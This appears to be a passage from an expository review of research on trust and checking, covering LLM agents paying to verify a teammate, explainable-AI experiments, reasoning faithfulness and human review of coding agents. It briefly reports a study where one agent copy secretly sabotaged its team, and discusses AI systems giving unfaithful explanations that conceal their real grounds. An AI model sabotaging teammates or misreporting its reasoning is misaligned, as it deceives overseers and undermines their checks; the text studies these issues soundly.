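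Both groups of experimenters also sold only accurate information. An investor who paid 5 tokens learned exactly what the trustee had done, and a tile never showed the wrong colour. The experiments can therefore show how people respond when opacity makes a check more expensive, but not when it makes the check less reliable. The motorist's half-blind check was worthless at any price for a mechanic with a *q* of 0.50. Someone who keeps buying information until she feels sure enough could easily pay for such a check, especially if she does not realise how much it misses.

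## Language-model agents that pay to check a teammate

The participants in Ma and colleagues' experiment thought they were judging a stranger's honesty. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had language models decide whether to trust a teammate that sometimes made arithmetic mistakes. The teammate followed a script and answered the same way whether or not anyone checked, so only its competence was in doubt. The six models tested were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

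### The escape-room game

Four players, A to D, need a four-part password to escape. Each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, and each player knows only its own puzzle. For the other three parts it can see which players have endorsed an answer, but it can't see the answer. In each round a player does one of three things:

- It passes.
- It pays one coin to see another player's puzzle, which it then solves for itself.
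- It volunteers a password, using answers that others have endorsed for any puzzle it has not solved.

A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the player who volunteered it. If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates one survivor at random. Each player starts with four coins, keeps what is left if it escapes, and scores nothing if it dies.

A, B and C are copies of the model under test, and D is the scripted teammate. Nobody announces D's mistakes, so the others have to infer them when two players endorse different answers to D's puzzle or when somebody dies because of a wrong password. A player can't check D's work directly until it spends a coin. It then knows the right answer, because any of these models can do one- and two-digit arithmetic.

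Models differ in how much they check before they know anything about D. With no memory of earlier games, Opus made 4.86 checks per game and GPT-5.1 made 2.80. (The scores imply that these are totals for the three copies together.) Raw counts would make GPT-5.1 look more trusting than Opus before D had done anything to earn trust, so Chen compared two versions of each model, one that carried a running summary from game to game and one that kept no memory between games. A model that skips checks out of laziness should skip them in both versions.

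### A teammate who is always right

The table gives the average number of checks per game. The numbers in brackets are the checks aimed at D, worked out by multiplying Chen's averages, so they are approximate.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 (1.18) | 1.33 (0.16) | 2.11 (0.52) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 (1.25) | 2.20 (0.53) | 2.19 (0.54) |
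| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 (0.20) | 0.42 (0.06) | 1.18 (0.56) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 (0.08) | 0.63 (0) | 2.76 (0.76) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 (0.28) | 1.15 (0.07) | 2.32 (0.46) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 (1.58) | 5.69 (1.38) | 5.17 (1.12) |

When D was reliable, the four more capable models cut their checks by 58% to 85%, and all four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Flash's small drop was not significant. Chen calls GPT-5.4-mini's drop significant in the main text, but the confidence interval in the appendix includes zero, so it is unclear whether the model formed any trust.

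The numbers in brackets show that most of the drop was in checks on the model's own copies, not on D. GPT-5.1 made 2.38 fewer checks a game once it had a memory, but only about 0.14 of those were checks on D, which it had rarely checked before. Even for Opus, D accounts for less than a third of the drop. Every model starts with the first two puzzles and reaches D's only in later rounds, so a team that escapes quickly may never get to D. The drop is good evidence that these models learn to rely on a team that keeps succeeding, but weaker evidence about what they think of D in particular.

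### What simple counting would recommend

Chen did not calculate how much a model ought to check, but a simple rule gives a benchmark. Suppose a player begins by treating every possible success rate for D as equally likely. If D's true rate is *s*, then *n* right answers in a row have probability *s*ⁿ, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all the rates from 0 to 1. For *n* + 1 right answers in a row, the average is 1/(*n* + 2). The probability that the next answer is right, given *n* right answers and no wrong ones, is the second average divided by the first:

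(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This gives 0.50 before D has answered anything, 0.67 after one right answer, 0.80 after three and 0.92 after ten. If D has also given *w* wrong answers, the probability is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *w* + 2). A player can keep this tally without paying for checks, since escaping with D's answer shows that it was right.

The required probability depends on the coins. Suppose a player has all four, is sure of every answer except D's, and expects nobody else to volunteer. If it volunteers without checking D, it gets 4*q* coins on average, where *q* is the probability that D is right. If it checks D first, it spends a coin and a round, and the game eliminates one of the four players in that round. It then has a three-in-four chance of surviving to escape with three coins, for an average of 2.25. Volunteering without checking is better once *q* exceeds 0.56, so a single right answer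 from D is enough to justify skipping the check.

If waiting were harmless, checking would be worth 3, and the player would need *q* above 0.75 before trusting the teammate, which takes three right answers. The random elimination therefore makes early trust the best policy in Chen's game. A model that checked a little longer would be making a mistake in this game, though the same behavior might be sensible in other settings.

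### After a mistake

When D got the first game wrong and every later game right, Opus and GPT-5.1 ended up checking more than they did with a reliable D but less than they did without memory. Gemini Pro returned to its no-memory level, at 2.76 checks a game. Chen reports that checking settled well above the level for a reliable D, but Sonnet checked about as often after the mistake (2.19 checks a game) as without it (2.20).

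The models also differed in whom they checked. GPT-5.1 aimed 7% of its checks at D when it had no memory and 48% after D's mistake. Gemini Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet aimed about a quarter of their checks at D in both cases. Chen describes both models as re-checking the whole team. That fits Opus, which checked more overall after the mistake than it did when D was reliable, but Sonnet's averages hardly changed.

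Opus and Sonnet also checked D more when it failed after a good start. When D answered correctly for three games and then failed in games 4 and 5, Opus averaged 2.51 checks a game and Sonnet 2.87, compared with 1.33 and 2.20 when D never failed. These averages leave out the two games D got wrong but include the three before them, so they probably understate how much the failures increased checking.

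Chen found that trust recovered more slowly than it formed, and compared this to people's tendency to give bad impressions more weight than good ones. But the counting rule also predicts slower recovery, without giving wrong answers extra weight. A record with no wrong answers reaches 0.80 after three right answers, while a record that starts with one wrong answer needs seven right ones to reach it. To show that a model has the bias, an experimenter would have to find its trust recovering more slowly than the rule predicts.

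### Whether the order of failures matters

The counting rule depends only on how many answers were right and wrong. Chen tested whether order mattered to the models by having D fail twice in 11 games, at different points. The figures for the two Claude models are:

| D's wrong answers | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share aimed at D | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share aimed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
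| Games 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| Games 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |
| Games 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |

Chen concludes that failures close together sustain suspicion far longer than failures spread apart, perhaps because two in a row more easily become a story about an unreliable D in the running summary. Two early failures drew far more checks to D than two spread ones, although the total number of checks was almost the same. Chen also claims, in the caption to the figures, that failures in games 4 and 5 kept suspicion well above the level for spread failures. This was true for Sonnet, but for Opus D's share of the checks was lower after those failures than after spread ones, at 27% against 37%.

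The three games before D's first mistake lower that 27% average. If Opus aimed 12% of its checks at D in those games, as it did with a reliable D, the six games after the mistakes would average about 35%, still no higher than the figure for spread failures.

These averages are also a poor test of the counting rule, because D's record at any moment depends on when it failed. Over the games that Chen counted, the rule would estimate D's reliability at an average of 0.58 if D failed in games 1 and 2, 0.61 if it failed in games 1 and 5, and 0.66 if it failed in games 4 and 5. A model that followed the rule would therefore trust D least in the first case and most in the last. Opus's figures follow this order, but Sonnet's do not.

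From game 6 on, D has the same record in all three cases, three right and two wrong, so any difference has to come from the order. Chen reports that in games 9 to 11, Opus aimed 55% of its checks at D when D had failed in games 1 and 2, and 39% when D had failed in games 4 and 5. GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro instead checked D more after the later failures (92% versus 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% versus 21% for Gemini Pro). Order therefore seems to matter, though not in the same direction for every model, and Chen reports no confidence intervals for these late games. A player that thinks D's competence can change could reasonably give recent failures more weight, which would explain the results for GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro but not for Opus.

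### What the scores reward

GPT-5.1 scored highest under every pattern of failures, from 3.80 coins per player when D was reliable to 2.60 when D failed in the first three games. Flash always scored lowest, between 0.69 and 1.17 coins. In the games with failures, 99% of Flash's deaths came from rounds when nobody volunteered. Chen takes this as a warning that forcing agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy.

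In those games Flash's three copies made an average of 5.61 checks between them, which cost each copy 1.87 coins and left it 2.13. Only 44% of the copies survived, which lowered their average to about 0.9 coins. GPT-5.1 spent 0.62 coins per copy, and 84% survived. Most of Flash's poor result comes from the elimination rule. If no copies had been eliminated, GPT-5.1 would have averaged about 3.4 coins and Flash 2.1, instead of 2.9 and 0.9.

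GPT-5.1's approach also had a drawback, since about 5% of its players died from wrong passwords in each game, compared with 0.6% of Flash's. In this game, a wrong password kills one player, and the others can try again. If a mistaken answer ruined the whole job and a delay did little harm, Flash's habits would look much better. Chen limits the warning to settings where inaction does harm.

The scores also don't show that forming trust earns a player more coins. With a reliable D, GPT-5.4-mini scored 3.44, more than Opus (3.39) or Sonnet (3.08), even though both had reduced their checking far more. GPT-5.4-mini had checked little from the start. Gemini Pro, which formed strong trust, fell to 1.86 when D's failures were spread out, below GPT-5.4-mini's 2.11. A player earns coins by checking little, whatever its reason. Refusing to volunteer isn't always a sign of distrust either. The volunteer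 takes all the risk and gets no extra reward, so a player may be waiting for another to go first.

Chen ran the reliable condition only five times per model and each pattern of failures ten times, and treats differences between models as descriptive. Confidence intervals from five runs tend to be too narrow. The large drops for the four capable models would very likely appear again in a larger experiment, but the finer differences in which agents suspect which teammates, and for how long, might not.

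### Needless checks and missing ones

Tests of newer models later in 2026 agree only partly with Chen's results. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) supplied the benchmark that Chen's game lacks. They wrote 324 short scenarios that state every probability and cost, so that they could calculate the best choice at each step. In 74 of these, a model could pay to test one of two partners before work began, and in 32 of the 74 no test was worth its price. In those 32, GPT-5.6 Sol never bought a test, while Gemini 3.8 Flash bought one in 26 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29.

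In one scenario, six of the seven models in the study paid 0.30 for a test that would save 0.046 on average. Of the 108 needless tests, 61 would have been worthless even for free, because no result could have led to a better decision. Some models also skipped worthwhile tests, with Claude Haiku 4.5 skipping 8 of 42.

Chu and Huang conclude that the frequency of checks is a poor measure of well-judged trust. This criticism applies to Chen's method, which shows that a record changes how much a model checks but not whether the change is the right size. Chu and Huang's results also weaken Chen's distinction between capable models that learn to trust and small ones that don't. Sonnet 4.6 was among the most trusting models in Chen's study, but its successor, Sonnet 5, did worst in Chu and Huang's. Sonnet 5 also never made the best choice in seven tasks where it could learn about a partner by giving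 the partner work, although it bought an audit every time in seven matching tasks where the audit provided the same knowledge.

*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a benchmark in which the models' main fault was checking too little. A model has to choose between candidates using facts held by several teammates. In one version, a teammate answers a slightly different question, such as giving the security clearance for April when the model needs the one for March, but will correct the mistake if asked. With reliable teammates, GPT-5.6 Sol got 98.7% of 1,000 tasks right and Claude Opus 5 got 96.7%. With the mistaken teammate, Opus 5 fell only to 90.7%, but Sol fell to 45.8% and never asked a corrective question in more than half of its attempts. When a teammate didn't reply, Sol noticed and still got 97.4% right.

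So the same model made almost perfect decisions about checking in one study but often failed to check in the other. This is probably because Chu and Huang told it that partners could fail and listed the test as an option with a price, while a plausible wrong answer comes with no such prompt. Huang and colleagues found some support for this when they gave six models hints, and four came close to their normal accuracy as the hints became more specific. Chen's game also offers a check in every round, so a model that does well in it may still not notice when it needs to check in ordinary work.

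### Vigilance, memory and blame

Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, found that suspicion could lower a team's performance even without Chen's elimination rule. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini ran a simulated kitchen for three minutes at a time, and in most episodes one of them had hidden instructions to undermine the others. Telling the rest to work out who was causing trouble helped against the saboteur that was hardest to spot, but it cut performance by 37.5% in kitchens with no saboteur.

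The teams named each kind of saboteur in at least 88% of episodes, but they tended to recover only when the message naming the saboteur also described what had gone wrong. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports a similar gap in repeated negotiations. Its agents identified a hidden adversary within a few games, but without guidance they did not get significantly better deals as a result. Both studies concern another agent's willingness to cooperate rather than its competence, so they are only indirect evidence about a teammate who can't add. Still, they make it less surprising that Gemini Pro could single out D and score badly anyway.

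More capable models seem to be better at judging peers by their record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) asked models to pick the most reliable of four peers from their past answers. On a set of hard science questions, the leading models picked correctly more than 85% of the time, while two small ones did so 40% to 52.5% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. This fits Chen's finding that trust formed mainly in the stronger models. But a longer memory doesn't always help. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), some models cooperated most when they could recall about five rounds or fewer, and a longer history appeared to slow the return of trust. Chen compared a running summary with no memory at all, which can't show the effect of a longer history.

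### When the checker is no better than the agent

In Chen's game, paying a coin always reveals the truth, but checks by AI agents on harder work can be far less accurate. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) gave two language models 30 dossiers of evidence about computer-network tasks, 24 of which contained a planted defect such as an outdated snapshot. Both models accepted all 30, while a simple program written to catch those particular defects rejected all 24. A check that passes everything is useless to a truster, yet an agent that paid for one would still look careful to an observer who counts checks.

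Several checkers may be little better than one if they share a weakness. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated what happens when nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each errs 20% of the time in ordinary cases, but in one case out of ten they all rely on the same bad evidence and each errs 90% of the time. A unanimous verdict is then wrong 24% of the time, and a truster who can make only a few checks should check the unanimous verdicts first. The numbers are invented, but the problem applies to any team built from copies of one model. Chen's three copies could safely vouch for each other's sums because the sums were easy. On a problem that the model tends to get wrong, all three might endorse the same wrong answer, with no disagreement to reveal the error.

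## Explanations that make an AI's answer cheaper to check

A truster can sometimes check an answer she could not have found herself, if the agent shows her enough of how it got there. For example, few people can factor a six-digit number, but anyone with a calculator can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Researchers in *explainable AI* have mostly failed to help people catch more of a system's mistakes by showing them more of its workings. In their experiments, people who saw an explanation usually accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer, and in some studies more often.

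### A line through a maze

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments took nearly as much effort as doing the task. They tested this by asking 731 online workers to work out which of a maze's four exits they could reach from the start, over a set of mazes. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies.

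Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion, while others also saw its route drawn as a line on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the line crossed a wall, so participants could check the suggestion by following the line instead of solving the maze. The outcome was *overreliance*, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that a participant accepted.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
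|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of the maze; line or no line | The line reduced overreliance in large mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
| 2 | 340, half of them from study 1 | Route as a line or as written directions | Less overreliance with the line, in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the explanation made a mistake | Least overreliance when the line turned blue after crossing a wall |
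| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 or 50 cents for each correct answer | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Pay that participants would give up to get an explanation | They gave up more for the line in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for the line than for directions |

The blue line also made people's answers more accurate in the large mazes. This matters because a participant who notices the crossed wall and then guesses among the other three exits does not count as overrelying, but will be wrong two times in three. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation. None of the 15 people who saw the blue line accepted a wrong suggestion, but each saw only about three wrong suggestions.

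The evidence that explanations help in hard tasks is stronger than the evidence that they do nothing in easier ones. The line reduced overreliance in large mazes by 1.74 on the scale of the paper's statistical model (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). The estimate for medium mazes was 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08), and the interval for small mazes was even wider. Both intervals include 1.74, so the line may have helped in smaller mazes too.

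Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust constant by never telling participants how accurate the AI was and giving no feedback after training. Participants in different groups therefore had little reason to form different opinions of the AI, yet those with an easier way to check accepted fewer of its mistakes. An observer who took every skipped check as a sign of trust would have concluded that people given written directions trusted the AI more than people given the line.

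### When following the line is worth the effort

The paper explains these results by the effort and benefit of each option. A participant can accept the suggestion, solve the maze herself, or use the explanation to check the suggestion. She tends to choose the option that gives her the most benefit for her effort, though she may do so without consciously comparing them.

Suppose a correct answer earns 50 cents and the AI is wrong one time in five. Solving a large maze takes effort that the participant values at 30 cents, while following a line takes 2 cents' worth and following written directions 15. A small maze takes only 3 cents' worth of effort to solve. If she makes no mistakes of her own, her choices are worth the following amounts, in cents:

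| Maze and explanation | Accept unchecked | Solve it herself | Check the AI's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with a line | 40 | 47 | 47.4 |
| Large, no explanation | 40 | 20 | – |
| Large, written directions | 40 | 20 | 29 |
| Large, with a line | 40 | 20 | 42 |

In the small maze, she catches every wrong suggestion with or without the line, so the line makes almost no difference. In the large maze, checking is better than accepting only when she has the line. If a correct answer earned 1 cent, no check could gain her more than a fifth of a cent, and she would do best to accept everything. Some of the real participants said they enjoyed the mazes, which would lead them to check more than this calculation predicts.

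When the line crosses a wall, she still has to solve the maze. Checking therefore beats accepting only if the effort of checking, *k*, is less than (1 − *q*)(*w* − *c*), where *q* is the AI's chance of being right, *w* the reward and *c* the effort of solving the maze. This is the one-shot rule with the effort of correcting a mistake subtracted from the reward. If solving the maze took more effort than the reward was worth, checking would not help her even if it took no effort, unless she could gain something by guessing.

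On this account, someone who accepts a wrong answer may still have made a sensible choice. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish *outcome-graded* reliance, which is appropriate only if the AI turns out to be right, from *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate if the AI was more likely to be right than the person. Someone who is right 60% of the time should accept the answers of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though a few will be wrong. The maze studies use an outcome-graded measure of overreliance, which counts the mistakes people missed without showing how many were worth the effort of catching.

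### A formula for apartment prices

The line in a maze is an unusual explanation because it shows whether the answer is right. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied the more common kind, which shows how a system arrived at its answer. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a simple statistical model. The simplest version used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms, adding about $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom.

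Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only the price it gave. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment, but everyone saw all eight facts and, with one exception, the same price from the model. Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model, not from how good it was.

People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at predicting what price the model would give, but they did not follow its prices any more closely on ordinary apartments. They should have, because the model alone did better on those apartments than people did, even with its help. People with the model's help still did better than people without it.

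The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The same thing happened in the second experiment, where the researchers cut prices to a tenth to bring them closer to prices in the rest of the country.

In the third experiment, participants estimated the price of every apartment before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. In the fourth, half the participants saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but it made no significant difference when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula's numbers distracted people from noticing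 that the apartment was unusual.

The fourth experiment is the better evidence for this. In the first two, participants could see their earlier guess of the model's prediction when they gave their final price. People who understood the formula had guessed high, and seeing that guess may have raised their final price. The fourth experiment left out the guess, and the harm from seeing the formula remained.

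Seeing the formula made one kind of check easy. Anyone who read "$350,000 per bathroom" could predict that the model would overprice an apartment with too many bathrooms, which is how the researchers chose their test cases. But a participant who knows how the model calculated a price still doesn't know what the apartment is worth, so to check the price she has to estimate it herself, just as she would without the formula.

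### What lets a person verify an answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare solving a maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Whether a type of explanation helps people verify an answer can depend on the question. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer by reading the highlighted text. But if it judges a film review to be favourable and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader still has to read the rest to find out that the reviewer hated the film.

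To support the argument, they sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 tests, the explanation did not allow verification and the team did not do better. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the team did better. In the other three, the team did better although the explanation did not allow verification, but it also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

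The pattern may look neater than it is, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known. It would be fairer to have people who had not seen the results do the sorting. Their standard of success is also strict, since an explanation that halves the number of mistakes people accept would count as a failure if the AI alone still did better than the person using it.

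A good check can still be valuable when the AI is usually wrong. In one example, Avery classifies 80% of images correctly and is helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If Avery can tell without effort when the AI is right, the team gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% right.

Few explanations are that conclusive. A route to one exit proves that a person can reach it, but not that it is the nearest exit. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to every exit to check which is nearest. A faulty explanation doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, because a system can be right for the wrong reason. In the maze studies, the suggested exit was always wrong when the route crossed a wall, so their results are a best case.

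Two abandoned studies fit this theory poorly. Before turning to mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people answer questions from Wikipedia text in which the AI's answer was highlighted. This is close to the Einstein example, so the highlight should have helped. They saw no sign of a large effect and stopped both studies early. They suggest that even the harder version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was easy to skim for key words. At least 17 of 57 participants in one group said they had skimmed, scanned or searched. If they are right, an explanation helps only if it makes the answer verifiable and checking takes much less effort than it would without the explanation. But they proposed this after seeing the results, and studies stopped early cannot rule out a moderate effect.

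Both accounts predict that a pricing formula will not help people catch mistakes, since it does not make a price easier to verify, but neither predicts that it will do harm. Explaining the harm requires the further assumption that reading an explanation uses up attention. A participant who studies the formula has less attention left for the apartment, where the evidence of the mistake is.

### Citations, confidence and displayed reasoning

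The maze experiments used a simulated solver with flawless explanations, and the apartment experiments used a formula with a few numbers. Systems built on language models can offer other aids to checking, such as citations, statements of confidence and a written account of their reasoning. The maze and apartment results suggest when each of these aids should help, but the experiments did not test them.

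A citation should work like the highlighted sentence about Einstein. If the source is reliable and the cited passage settles the question, the reader can check the answer by reading that passage instead of searching for the answer herself. No passage settles a question such as whether a firm should sign a contract. A reader who never opens the source has not checked anything, though the citation may reassure her. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which the mere presence of an explanation increased people's trust in an AI's answer, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality.

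An AI's stated confidence can help a truster decide which answers to check, though it does not verify them. With the motorist's stakes and a perfect check costing 20, she should rely on an answer that is 99% likely to be right and check one that is 70% likely. This works only if the stated figures are accurate. If a system claimed 99% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time, she would skip checks she should make and incur the same loss as the motorist who overestimated her mechanic.

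The reasoning an AI displays may not describe how it reached its answer. An explanation that does so accurately is called *faithful*. Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation helps people verify the answer. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people often reach an answer by fast intuition and justify it afterwards by slower reasoning. Such a justification is unfaithful, but it can still show that the answer is right. A mathematical proof, for example, is valid even if its author first guessed the result.

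The argument does not apply when the reasoning cannot prove the answer. Suppose a system ranks job applicants and writes that it put one first because of her experience, when it actually favoured her university. An employer who wants to know whether the system judged the applicants on proper grounds can read this explanation in seconds and find nothing wrong. The employer could find out only from a faithful account of how the system ranked them.

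Unfaithful reasoning therefore makes a check both easier and less useful. With the motorist's stakes, suppose that reading the reasoning takes effort equivalent to 2, exposes only one bad answer in ten, and never casts doubt on a good one. Reading first is then worth 100*q* − 360(1 − *q*) − 2. If the only alternatives are to rely on the answer without reading the reasoning or to do without the answer, reading first is best only when *q* is between about 0.79 and 0.95. A thorough check at 60 is better than reading when *q* is below about 0.84. Like the motorist's half-blind check, such reasoning is of little use to a truster who doubts the agent.

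She is in much more danger if she assumes the reasoning is a faithful account. If *q* is 0.50 and she believes that reading exposes every bad answer, she expects to gain 48 on average by relying on the answers that pass. She will actually lose 132 on average, whereas she would have lost nothing without the system. This mistake is worse than skipping a check, because even a careful person who reads every line will make it.

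Faithfulness also matters when a truster deals with the same system repeatedly. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help her learn what the system can and cannot do. The employer who reads unfaithful explanations that always mention experience will learn the wrong lesson about when to overrule the ranking. The studies they cite found no significant difference in people's decisions between models simple enough to read directly and after-the-fact approximations of complex ones. This finding is not reassuring, because neither kind of explanation usually lets people verify an answer.

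### Whether trust requires transparency

The experiments test whether seeing inside a system helps people check it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should trust a system they cannot see inside. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, holds that trust requires transparency. He grants that a customer can rely on a barista with only evidence of competence, but he argues that trust also requires good reason to believe that the other party will act on one's behalf, which includes respecting one's values.

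Von Eschenbach gives the example of a broker who knows that her client is committed to fighting climate change. If she earns him a good return by investing in coal, he may rightly feel betrayed, although she did what he hired her to do. To judge her trustworthy, he needs some insight into how and why she chooses investments. Von Eschenbach concludes that people may judge an opaque AI system reliable but have no proper grounds to trust it. Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the records of 700,000 patients, predicted some diseases better than people or simpler programs could, but its developers could not tell a patient what had led to a prediction.

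Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, defend reliance on opaque computer simulations. A simulation is opaque to a scientist when she cannot access and check every step that leads to its result, and most simulations have far too many steps for anyone to do so. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory of knowledge. It holds that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. A good cup of coffee may be luck, but if it came from a reliable espresso machine, the next cup will probably be good too.

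They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements of the world;
- agreement between models built in different ways;
- the past successes and failures of the techniques used;
- the judgment of experts.

Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy illustrate the second. One modelled individual people and the other modelled whole populations, but they agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. They differed by 5% to 10% on how many people it would affect, and the researchers could trace the difference to an assumption in one of the simulations. A long record of correct results is therefore only part of the case for reliability, and the statistical limits on testing a driverless car from outside do not apply to the whole case.

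The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Durán and Formanek ask whether a result is true, which is a question about competence. Von Eschenbach mainly asks whether an agent serves the truster's interests, which is closer to a question about willingness, although an AI system may fail to serve them without wanting anything. They disagree only if outside evidence can also answer the second question.

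A reliabilist can reply that it often does. Von Eschenbach discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the program was much more likely to mislabel Black defendants as high-risk than white defendants. Discovering this requires knowing the scores and what the defendants did afterwards, but not how the program works. Similarly, the client could learn about the coal from a list of his investments, without knowing how the broker thinks.

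The best counterargument is that outside tests reveal only what someone thought to test for. Later studies questioned ProPublica's conclusion about race, but von Eschenbach notes that they also raised other serious concerns that the program's secrecy had kept hidden. Tests of competence have the same limit. The apartment model explained a respectable 82% of the variation in prices, and no test on ordinary apartments would have revealed its trouble with bathrooms, though anyone who understood the formula could have predicted it.

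Transparency in turn depends on evidence of reliability. Durán and Formanek require a scientist to have reasons to think her verification methods are reliable, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. Explanations need such reasons too. If an AI system describes its own reasoning, a truster needs evidence that such descriptions are faithful before she can learn from them how the system works, and that evidence has to come from somewhere other than the descriptions.

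Von Eschenbach doubts that explainable AI can make such systems clear to most people. He recommends making the people and institutions around a system more trustworthy, which could include the experts Durán and Formanek also rely on. For the apartment model, a statistician could study the formula and arrange a warning, like the one in the fourth experiment, for apartments it is likely to misprice.

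## Programmers who review the work of coding agents

The maze and apartment experiments gave people a short series of answers to check. Programmers who use a *coding agent*, an AI program that writes and runs code by itself, may check its work every day for months. Over that time the agent builds a track record, its developer releases better versions, and it writes more code than its users have time to read. Field data show that people check each piece of work less as this happens. It is harder to tell whether they are right to do so, because the data rarely show which faults they missed.

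### From approving every step to stepping in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had all its actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

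Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one instruction. Anthropic attributes both increases to a change in how users supervise the agent. Users who approve each command can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to stop it when it goes wrong.

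The shift to automatic approval could account for the whole increase in interruptions. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when approval is automatic. If the share of turns on automatic approval goes from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate goes from 5% to 9%, although nobody has become more watchful.

Not every interruption is a check. In a large sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had already had enough help in 7%. Turns also vary in length. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an instruction from an expert in the task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. If turns lengthen in the same proportion as users gain experience, interruptions per action would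 fall from 1% to 0.75%.

Anthropic was studying its own customers using its own product, and it could see what they clicked but not how attentive they were. Users who stayed for 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Others among them may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told the engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A *pull request* is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times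 as many, and by the end of the study the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. By the paper's more cautious estimate, the AI tools probably account for an increase of about 1.5 times.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
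|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Human reviewers did more work even though the percentages fell, because there were 3.1 times as many pull requests. The number that received a written comment from a person rose by about two thirds, while the number that received none roughly quadrupled. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many without comment.

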